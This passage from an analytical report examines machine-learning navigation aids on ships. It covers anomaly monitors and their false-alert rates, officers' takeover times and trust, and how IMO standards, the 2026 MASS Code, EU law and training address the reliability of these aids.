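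The simulations included no other traffic and no operators. They covered only the vessel's motion, so they do not show that a similar monitor would recognise an unfamiliar hull in a camera picture. Isaku and colleagues mention an earlier program, SelfOracle, that applies an autoencoder to pictures, but this approach would need separate tests on pictures of the sea, with its waves and reflections.

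### Why most alerts can be false

Unfamiliar states are rare on an ordinary voyage, so even a good monitor may raise mostly false alerts. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 checks fall on unfamiliar states. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar states will raise, on average, 9.5 true alerts and 99.9 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alerts will be true. At one check a second, 10,000 checks take less than three hours, so the officer would get an alert about every minute and a half.

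In general, if u is the share of states that are unfamiliar, d the share of those that the monitor catches and f the share of normal states that it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is

du / (du + f(1 − u))

In this example, f would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half the alerts to be real. The simulated surface craft achieved 0.05 per cent in a stronger current. At the cargo ship's worst rate of 35 per cent, the same 10,000 checks would raise about 3,500 alerts.

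The calculation counts individual checks, whereas a sensible program would combine consecutive flags into one alert. If each false episode lasted 20 seconds, the 100 false flags would amount to five alerts. The ten unfamiliar states might also belong to a single event, in which case false alerts would outnumber real ones by five to one. Requiring several flags in a row before alerting removes isolated errors, but not those that persist throughout a turn.

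Silence from such a monitor is much better evidence than an alert. The chance that the state is unfamiliar is 1 in 1,000 before a check, and about 1 in 20,000 if the monitor then raises no alert. An officer would therefore learn from experience that most alerts are false and that silence can usually be trusted. Both lessons discourage checking, and the first leads officers to silence alarms without reading them, as many do with ECDIS.

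### Two monitors on the water

Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, tested a monitor on a research workboat over five days in June 2026. The monitor relies mainly on established statistical methods, but it addresses the same problem of when to hand control to a person. The boat made 40 runs covering a restricted channel, the approach to a berth, docking and mooring. In 16 of them, the researchers deliberately degraded one or more sensors, for example by interrupting satellite positioning or obscuring a camera.

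The program calculates a protection level, a distance that the error in the boat's estimated position should not exceed. It compares this with an alert limit, which was 2 metres in the channel and half a metre during docking. When the program can no longer confirm that the position is accurate enough, it restricts its own authority even if the boat seems to have plenty of room, because the position data may be wrong. An officer could interpret a protection level more easily than a confidence score, since it is a distance that can be compared with a limit.

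The program identified all 64 data records taken during a fault and raised no false alarm in the other 416. On average, it detected a fault in 3.2 seconds, and the operator responded in 4.8 seconds. But even if the 416 records were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.7 per cent, or about 70 false alerts in 10,000 checks. The protection level, which is the program's stated bound on its position error, also failed once. When the satellite signal dropped out, the error reached 1.66 metres, which exceeded the bound but not the 2-metre limit.

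Sometimes all the sensors work, but the danger depends on what the scene means. A diver's flag, for instance, means that there may be people in the water. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes Semantic Lookout, a system built for such cases. A fast program picks out unusual camera pictures. A slower vision-language model, trained on pictures and text from the internet, then selects one of several short tracks over open water or keeps the boat where it is. The operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

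The researchers tested how the system chose manoeuvres in 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in under ten seconds recognised most of what slower models recognised, and in scenes with a fire the system kept farther away than methods that considered only geometry. A live run in a harbour showed that the alert, the manoeuvre and the handover could work together. The evidence that the fast program raises the alert when it should is much weaker, because it comes from a small supporting experiment.

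A cautious manoeuvre, such as slowing or stopping, gives the operator time to understand the situation. In open water, however, it can create a new problem if the ship has a duty to stand on.

### How many minutes the officer has

Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each will meet in 12 minutes if they start 6 nautical miles apart, and in 4 minutes if they start 2 nautical miles apart. How quickly anyone acts depends on where the officer is and what they are doing.

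Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on highly automated inland vessels (Shyshova and colleagues, 2024) which suggest that a person already at the controls needs more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified situations. To study takeover by a person elsewhere on the ship, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners for *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025). They reasoned that a master called by the officer of the watch is in much the same position as someone called by an automated ship.

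The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. Nine estimated five minutes in an emergency, and the longest estimate was ten. Estimates did not vary with experience. They come from memory, and the masters may have been slower than they remember.

The longer the delay, the closer the ships pass. If the officer turns 30 degrees when the ships are a distance d apart, and the other ship keeps its course and speed, they pass at d × sin 15°, or about a quarter of d.

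| Delay before the turn | Passing distance after an alert at 6 miles | Passing distance after an alert at 2 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1.5 miles | 0.47 miles |
| 2.9 minutes | 1.2 miles | 0.14 miles |
| 5 minutes | 0.9 miles | Collision before the turn |
| 10 minutes | 0.26 miles | Collision before the turn |

The table assumes that ships turn instantly, although a large ship takes time to turn. Even with this assumption, an average master called at 2 miles would pass the other ship with about 260 metres between their centres, little more than the length of a large bulk carrier.

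The masters recalled having an average of 8.1 minutes available in their most stressful emergency. A camera monitor may give less, because a ship at 15 knots covers a mile in four minutes and the monitor may not recognise a small boat until it is a mile away. Some envelope limits allow much more notice, because a forecast can predict fog and the planned route shows when the ship will enter a busy strait. Designers should use early warnings wherever they can and keep sudden calls for events nobody could foresee.

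Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 gamers and navigators in simulated emergencies that allowed them 20 or 60 seconds. According to Christensen and colleagues, the shorter time materially affected the outcome, and having no decision-support system made this worse. Participants also performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one.

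### What the call should tell the officer

An officer called by an aid spends part of the takeover time finding out why. When masters in Wróbel and colleagues' survey recalled their most stressful emergency, 27 of 37 rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the messages and alarms from bridge equipment. Eleven called the equipment's messages ineffective. An officer can explain what has happened and answer questions, while an alarm often shows only that some value has crossed a limit.

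Kondratyev and colleagues' system attaches a short explanation to each recommendation, giving the main hazard, the condition that triggered the change, the time or distance remaining and a proposed action. ODDIT's basic output indicates only that a state is unfamiliar, so the officer has to find the cause. Because the reconstruction error adds up the differences in separate values, a display could easily show which value contributed most. A message such as "Unfamiliar rate of turn" would at least direct the officer to the rudder.

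### Trust while a ship avoids a collision

An officer called by the system still has to decide whether to let it carry on. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examines how trust changes during a manoeuvre. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Wuhan University of Technology showed 26 seafarers, including captains, officers and pilots, a simulated ship. The seafarers believed it was autonomous, but an experienced operator was steering it.

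The ship, a 225-metre bulk carrier, had to give way to a container ship crossing from starboard. It turned to starboard in three runs, once at the usual time, once early and once at the last moment, and to port in another. It avoided a collision every time, and the participants could not intervene. After each run, they rated their trust on a seven-point scale for five stages of the run, from start to end.

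Average trust ranged from 3.62 to 3.94. It rose slightly during routine navigation, fell when the ship selected and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. The falls were statistically significant (p-values from 0.01 to 0.036). The whole range was only 0.32 points, and the standard deviation of the ratings was about 1.5, though Song and colleagues call the decline sharp.

Participants trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard than when it turned to port against the COLREGs (p < 0.001). But the way trust changed over the five stages did not differ significantly between the runs (p = 0.725). Trust seems to have dipped when the ship turned, whether or not the turn was a good one. Extra caution at that moment could be useful, but if doubt rises equally for good and bad turns, it does not help an officer decide which turn to stop.

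Differences between individuals explained 43 per cent of the variation in trust, while the runs, stages and participants' backgrounds together explained another 34 per cent. Seafarers with less than five years' experience reported high and steady trust, while those with more than eight years started lower and became slightly more doubtful. This is weak evidence because the less experienced group had only five participants, but it fits the concern that junior officers would question an aid least.

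Participants rated every stage after the run ended, so their ratings for the start may reflect what happened later. The report also lists 20 people in each of two groups, which does not match a total of 26. More importantly, the simulated ship never called for help and never failed, so the results do not show how trust changes after the system gives a false alert or misses a danger.

### When officers depend on the call

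Murray and colleagues want an automatic call partly because people do not stay alert while supervising automation. A dependable call may make this worse by giving officers a reason to stop watching, as the position alarm seems to have done on the *Royal Majesty*. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that operators who seldom need to intervene will lose their skills and their "ship sense". They would then be less able to take over when called, and less likely to notice trouble if no call came.

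The harm done when an officer relies on the monitor and stops watching depends on how good the monitor is. Suppose an attentive officer alone would notice 80 of 100 unfamiliar situations, and a monitor catches 95. If the officer keeps watching and notices four of the other five, only one goes unnoticed. If the officer stops watching, five do, still far fewer than the 20 an attentive officer would miss alone. But if the monitor catches only 70 at sea, an officer who has stopped watching misses 30, and would be safer keeping watch without it.

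The figure of 80 may be too generous, because real officers get tired, but the calculation includes only the situations that the monitor is designed to catch. An officer who stops looking out also misses the ordinary yacht on a collision course, which the camera may have missed too, even though the model is familiar with yachts.

Designers could reduce the temptation to stop paying attention by having the aid show continuously how close it is to its limits, instead of only calling the officer when it needs help. Officers could then see visibility or position accuracy getting worse and start paying closer attention before they had to act. But the display helps only if officers look at it, and they may stop checking a reading that stays normal for weeks.

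Veitch and colleagues included emergencies that participants had to detect without a call, after 5 or 30 minutes of passive monitoring. This is the right kind of test, but a watch often lasts four hours and habits can take months to form. To measure the effect on lookout, researchers could give a monitor to some crews for several months and not to others, then test both groups in a simulator with a hazard that the monitor does not flag.

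## What rules and training require officers to be told

International standards require navigation displays on ordinary ships to mark data that are doubtful or have failed. IMO wrote those standards for sensors such as satellite receivers, and they are poorly suited to the output of a learned model. IMO's 2026 code for autonomous ships has stronger provisions on understanding and overriding software, but it is voluntary and probably does not cover a camera system or manoeuvre adviser that only informs the officer.

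### Doubtful and failed data on an ordinary bridge

An integrated navigation system puts at least route monitoring and collision avoidance on shared screens. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007) sets out what systems installed from 2011 onwards should do. The resolution is a recommendation, but SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, requires navigation systems to have type approval and meet the appropriate standards.

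The system should check its data in three ways. A validity check rejects data that the source has flagged as unusable, as the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver did with its status code. A plausibility check rejects values outside the normal range, such as a speed of 90 knots for a cargo ship. An integrity check compares the data with data from an independent source, if there is one. The system should warn the officer when data in use become invalid. If the integrity check fails or is impossible, the system should warn the officer and keep the data away from automatic steering.

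These checks would probably have exposed the *Royal Majesty*'s fault, and the warning would have been harder to miss than a one-second chirp. Under the 2007 standard, a warning sounds briefly and then flashes until somebody acknowledges it. If nobody responds within 60 seconds, it normally becomes an alarm, which sounds until somebody acknowledges it. The officer can silence the alarm only temporarily. The standard also calls for one alert per situation, where practicable, and an explanation on request. The 2026 pilots' survey suggests that many bridges fall well short of these aims.

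The integrity check is reliable only to the extent that its two sources are independent. For example, a spoofer would mislead two satellite receivers on the same mast, even though they are separate sensors.

Under IMO's *Performance Standards for the Presentation of Navigation-Related Information on Shipborne Navigational Displays* (2004), the display should show officers the source and validity of information and, where possible, its integrity. If the display uses colour, low-integrity information is yellow and invalid information is red. The display may also give a percentage. IMO amended this standard in 2019, and a current International Electrotechnical Commission test standard (IEC, 2021) still covers the marking of source, validity and integrity.

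ManualsOnline's *Navigation Sensors*, a chapter of a Furuno radar manual, gives an example of these markings. "Passed", in green, means that the data look normal and agree with another source. "Doubtful", in yellow, means that the data look normal but there is nothing to compare them with. "Failed", in orange, means that the data are far from the predicted value. On a ship with one gyrocompass, the heading is "Doubtful" while the ship is stopped, because there is no direction of travel to compare it with, and becomes "Passed" when the ship starts to move. The compass is equally accurate in both cases, so an officer who took "Doubtful" to mean "probably wrong" would misread the display.

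### A camera's output under the same standards

The standard for integrated systems also applies to any extra function a manufacturer builds in, and the display standard covers equipment that has no IMO standard of its own. A camera system with a screen on the bridge should therefore identify the source of its information and mark anything invalid or of low integrity.

The checks are harder to apply to a detection. Suppose a camera system built into an integrated system reports a fishing boat 1.2 miles away with a score of 0.85. The message is valid and the distance is plausible. If the radar shows an echo in the same place, the detection also passes the integrity check. If the boat is wooden, returns no echo and has no AIS, the system has nothing to compare the detection with, and the standard, read literally, would require a warning. The officer would therefore get the most warnings about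 boats that only the camera detects, which is where the camera is most useful.

A small "camera only" label beside the boat would be better, though no label can help with a boat the camera has missed. The display standard already requires a similar label to show whether information on another ship comes from radar, AIS or both.

The standards are even less suited to a manoeuvre adviser. Its inputs can pass all three checks while the turn it recommends is still a bad one, and no second sensor measures the right turn. The paragraph that allows displays to show percentages also does not require them to be accurate. A display could show 90 per cent for detections that are right 75 per cent of the time without breaching it.

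IMO defines integrity partly as providing information "within the specified accuracy". Radar must meet a specification that includes the distance at which it must detect a 10-metre boat. Neither of these standards contains an equivalent specification for a camera that recognises ships.

### What the MASS Code requires

IMO adopted its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The code deals much more directly with the relationship between people and software, but it is voluntary, so its provisions use "should".

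Under section 8.7, the people in charge, whether on board or in a control centre ashore, should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override the system. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. A human master remains responsible whatever the system is doing.

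The Code does not specify how many minutes count as "ample". Unless the authority approving the ship sets a number, a designer who allows one minute and another who allows ten could both claim to comply. Masters in Wróbel and colleagues' survey estimated that they would need 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency.

Section 10.4 states that software should be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes", and that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including how its developers built it. Taken literally, this is hard to achieve with a neural network. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz suggests a more workable reading, in which an explanation need not reconstruct every computational step if it lets a person judge whether the output is reliable in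 the conditions for which the system was designed.

That reading would change what officers see. The importance scores in the Antwerp survey, which showed how much a decision depended on rudder or speed, would fail da Luz's test because they give no information about reliability. But the Code does not define "explainable", so a manufacturer could offer such scores and argue that they comply.

Under section 10.7, software should give operators "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information". It should also let them verify the accuracy of its output at any time, through "timely indicators of task status". An indicator that the detector is running does not show whether it has found the yacht ahead. The word "unambiguous" could do harm if designers take it as a reason to hide doubt. Wärtsilä's adviser classed a borderline encounter as a crossing without indicating any doubt. A message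 such as "crossing or overtaking: unclear" would be just as plain and more accurate.

Under section 16.5, the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. This provision is the easiest to inspect because a surveyor can operate the override and see what happens. But the override helps only someone who has realised that something is wrong.

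Under the Code, each autonomous or remotely operated system should also be able to detect whether it is inside its operational design domain, the Code's term for the conditions in which an individual system can work as intended. Van de Merwe's slides did not specify whether the system or the supervisor has to do this. An alert should follow when a critical system leaves its domain or is about to. This is close to what Murray and colleagues proposed in 2022. The Code calls for as few alerts as possible but sets no limit on false alerts or on missed departures from the domain.

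The Code calls for an additional survey after major software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. A retrained detector could be unchanged in all three respects and still miss boats that the earlier version detected. That change would have to be found under the broader provision that software should be tested throughout its life.

### Which ships the Code covers

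The Code applies to cargo ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller vessels as far as practicable. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the Code covers individual autonomous or remote functions even when a crew on board performs the others. A ship with a full crew could therefore come under the Code if a program steers it around traffic by itself.

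The definitions are less clear about purely advisory aids. Under the preamble, enhanced automation does not make a ship autonomous, but technology "augmenting or replacing" the crew's functions does. A camera that helps the lookout augments a function. The Code also defines an autonomous process as one designed to determine "control actions" without human intervention. These actions include acquiring and analysing information, and a detector does both.

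Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, worked from an advanced draft of the Code and treated the replacement of crew functions as the main test of whether it applies. By that test, the Code would not cover a navigation aid that only advises officers. Friedman also sees a contradiction in defining autonomy by the absence of human intervention while requiring human oversight, and doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous under the Code.

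Under its application clause, the Code applies only when the ship's flag state, the country that registers it, considers compliance with other rules impracticable or insufficient. An officer with an advisory camera can still keep the lookout that Rule 5 requires, and the ship can comply with the other rules, so this condition is normally not met. A camera system or manoeuvre adviser on an ordinary crewed ship therefore almost certainly falls outside the Code.

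That could change depending on how a company uses the aid. If an owner took the lookout off the bridge at night and relied on the camera instead, the camera would be replacing a crew function. Wärtsilä's adviser can turn the ship once the officer accepts a suggestion, so a person still decides. A version that turned unless the officer objected within 30 seconds would be much closer to the systems the Code covers.

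Under the Code, a detector on an autonomous ship should have documented limits and give an alert when it exceeds them. The Code does not call for either when the same detector advises a lone officer at night, even though the officer may depend on it just as much. Owners and flag states could still ask suppliers of advisory aids to meet the same provisions.

### The timetable for a mandatory code

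According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the Maritime Safety Committee was due to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to develop a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which governments try out the voluntary Code. Work on a mandatory version would follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. According to DNV, the committee recognised that it may have to revisit the 2032 date. IMO could settle the mandatory version's wording before the most useful evidence is available, because that version does not have to wait for the experience phase to finish.

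Da Luz argues that the phase should record near misses, competing alerts and attempts to override a system under time pressure, as well as voyages without accidents. The Code already calls for systems to keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Researchers could use such records to compare the confidence shown for each detection with what the object turned out to be, although the records would not include vessels that the system missed.

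### European law and the classification societies

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act sets duties for high-risk systems that would suit these aids well. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies those duties only indirectly to high-risk systems in products under the EU's marine equipment directive, through the European Commission, which must take them into account when it sets technical specifications and test standards under the directive. The duties require instructions for use to state the system's level of accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. The design must also help the people who oversee the system stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

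The EU's Marine Equipment Directive covers equipment that needs a flag state's approval under international conventions. An optional camera system may therefore fall outside it, and the EU AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses does not include ship navigation. Whether or not the directive covers an advisory aid, the manufacturer can probably sell it in Europe without giving officers the accuracy figures that the Act requires for other high-risk products.

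Classification societies have influence through the approval of ships. Their international association, IACS (2026), contributed definitions and technical input to the MASS Code. A flag state may authorise a recognised organisation to issue the certificates. An applicant for approval should supply a risk assessment and design documents. For each system, the documents should state the conditions in which it operates safely, its reasonably foreseeable malfunctions and the extent of human involvement.

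This disclosure is useful, but it goes first to the authority that approves the ship. The operating company should then take the capabilities and limitations of autonomous functions into account in its procedures. Whether the officer sees a miss rate depends on what the company passes on. A classification society that wanted to require more of suppliers could start by asking for precision and recall, which Lloyd's Register included in its framework for assessing Orca AI's system.

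### Half an hour to learn the equipment

The STCW Code already requires officers to know the capabilities and limitations of every electronic aid on board. IMO's 2007 standard for integrated navigation systems requires manufacturers to supply training material for the ship's actual installation. The material should explain the system's functions, limitations and alerts, and when officers should use an automatic mode with caution or not at all. It can be a video, a computer course or a manual.

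A qualified officer should normally finish the course in 30 minutes, not counting radar and ECDIS. IMO's reason for keeping it short is that people are more likely to complete a short course. Half an hour would be enough to show an officer a dozen pictures of vessels that a camera system missed, for example in glare or when a large hull ran off the edge of the picture. But the 30 minutes is an expected duration, and the standard includes no test of what the officer has understood.

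The MASS Code goes further for the ships it covers. Crew members should have additional training in the ship's technology, with evidence that they can operate it. Remote operators should demonstrate their knowledge and understanding and have these evaluated. Of all these rules, this provision comes closest to a test of users' understanding, although the Code gives no syllabus or pass mark.

Ordinary training seems to lag well behind the equipment. SuperyachtNews' *Maritime workforce not keeping pace with digital change, warns new global study* reports a World Maritime University survey of 532 seafarers in 64 countries. More than 80 per cent received training in digital skills rarely or not at all, and only 13 per cent found that shore-based courses consistently matched the systems on board. The first figure is imprecise because the study found no shared understanding of what "digital skills"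 means. The second is more relevant to machine-learning aids, which can behave differently from one version of a product to another.

### The Nautical Institute's casualty review

The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, published *The evidence, the gaps and the way forward* in September 2026 as the first in a series of reports on technology and seafarers. The Maritime Executive ran the institute's press release as *Seafarer Experience Must Shape Maritime Technology* (2026). The researchers reviewed 471 maritime casualties from 2005 to 2025. In 43.1 per cent of them, at least one human-factor cause related to equipment and workplace conditions.

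Technology was identified as the direct cause in only 35 cases. Of these, 89 per cent also involved failures of safety management and 77 per cent involved inadequate resources. Technology-related casualties more often involved people misusing, misunderstanding or ignoring systems than hardware breaking. Seafarers' complaints included poor familiarisation, inconsistent interfaces and too many alarms.

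The review supports the case for training on the equipment actually fitted, but it provides little evidence about machine learning, because most of the period it covers came before such aids were common on ships. The 89 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without the rate of safety management failures in the other 436 cases, which might be just as high. The phrase "misunderstood or ignored" also combines over-reliance with neglect. It would cover both an officer who trusted a faulty position, who needs a reason to check it, and one who silenced a correct alarm, who needs a reason to heed it.

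### A proposed drill in explaining a conflict

Tsipursky (2026), in *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill*, proposes an exercise aimed at the first kind of error. An assistant presents a reassuring summary of a developing situation, and the instructor then supplies a conflicting observation from a separate source. The trainee has to explain the discrepancy before deciding what to believe. The instructor looks for four things:

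- whether the trainee can state what the summary actually claims
- which observations would confirm or contradict it
- what remains unknown
- when the matter has to go to the officer or master with authority to decide

The drill is a proposal in an opinion article, and Tsipursky describes the example as hypothetical and gives no test results.

The two crossing ships from the earlier example would make a good training scenario. The aid assumes that the other ship is making 10 knots and predicts a pass at 0.64 miles. The instructor then reports that the other ship's compass bearing has not changed for five minutes. A good answer would be that the prediction depends on the assumed speed, that the steady bearing contradicts the prediction, that the true speed is unknown, and that the officer must assume a risk of collision in the meantime.

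This drill is more demanding than reading a manual, and more promising than a briefing such as the one in the Caskade experiment, after which students still followed most of the bad advice. But the instructor does the hardest part for the trainees by supplying the second observation, that the bearing is steady. On watch, officers have to decide to take the bearing without being prompted. A later stage of the drill could leave trainees to find the conflict themselves.

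The exercises should also include some in which the aid is right and the other observation is a mistake like that of the *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer, who took one buoy for another. Otherwise trainees may simply learn to distrust the aid. Suppose a test contains 20 recommendations, of which 4 are wrong. Untrained officers reject 2 of the wrong ones and 1 of the 16 right ones, so they judge 17 correctly. Trained officers reject 3 of the wrong ones but 4 of the right ones, so they judge 15 correctly. They catch one more error but reject three more good recommendations. That might be worthwhile if accepting the wrong recommendation meant a collision, but a report that counted only the errors caught would make the training look better than it was.

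A maritime academy could test the drill by assigning it to a random half of its cadets. Some weeks later, all the cadets would do the same simulator exercise, without being told that the aid would sometimes be wrong.

### Can a rule set a measurable standard?

The rules set no limit on the gap between a displayed confidence and how often the output is right, no maximum rate of missed vessels for a learned detector, and no minimum score in a test of officers' understanding. They do give figures for many other things, such as 60 seconds before a warning becomes an alarm, 30 minutes for familiarisation and 30 days for keeping data.

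IMO avoids such figures in the MASS Code because it designed the Code to be goal-based and neutral between technologies. A limit written for today's confidence scores might make no sense for a future system that shows none, and manufacturers could treat a weak limit as a target and do no better. Without such figures, however, two aids can both satisfy the terms "accurate" and "sufficient" while one misses three times as many small boats as the other. An officer who moves between ships has no common figure for comparing them.

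A calibration limit would be practical to test. To check whether a displayed 90 per cent is accurate to within 5 percentage points, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a tester needs about 140 independent detections (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²). Testing large and small vessels separately by day, at night, in rain and in fog would take eight such sets, or about 1,100 detections. Each detection would have to be of a different vessel, and some should come from waters absent from the training data. The rule would also need a limit on missed vessels, because calibration does not measure them.

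The limit on missed vessels can apply to any technology if it specifies the result instead of the method. IMO's radar standard already does this by requiring radar to detect a 10-metre boat. A similar rule could require any aid sold as a lookout to detect such a boat at one mile in a stated share of approaches, by day and by night. Under the MASS Code, the applicant and the flag state agree the criteria for approving each ship, so a flag state could include such a figure in an approval without waiting for 2032.
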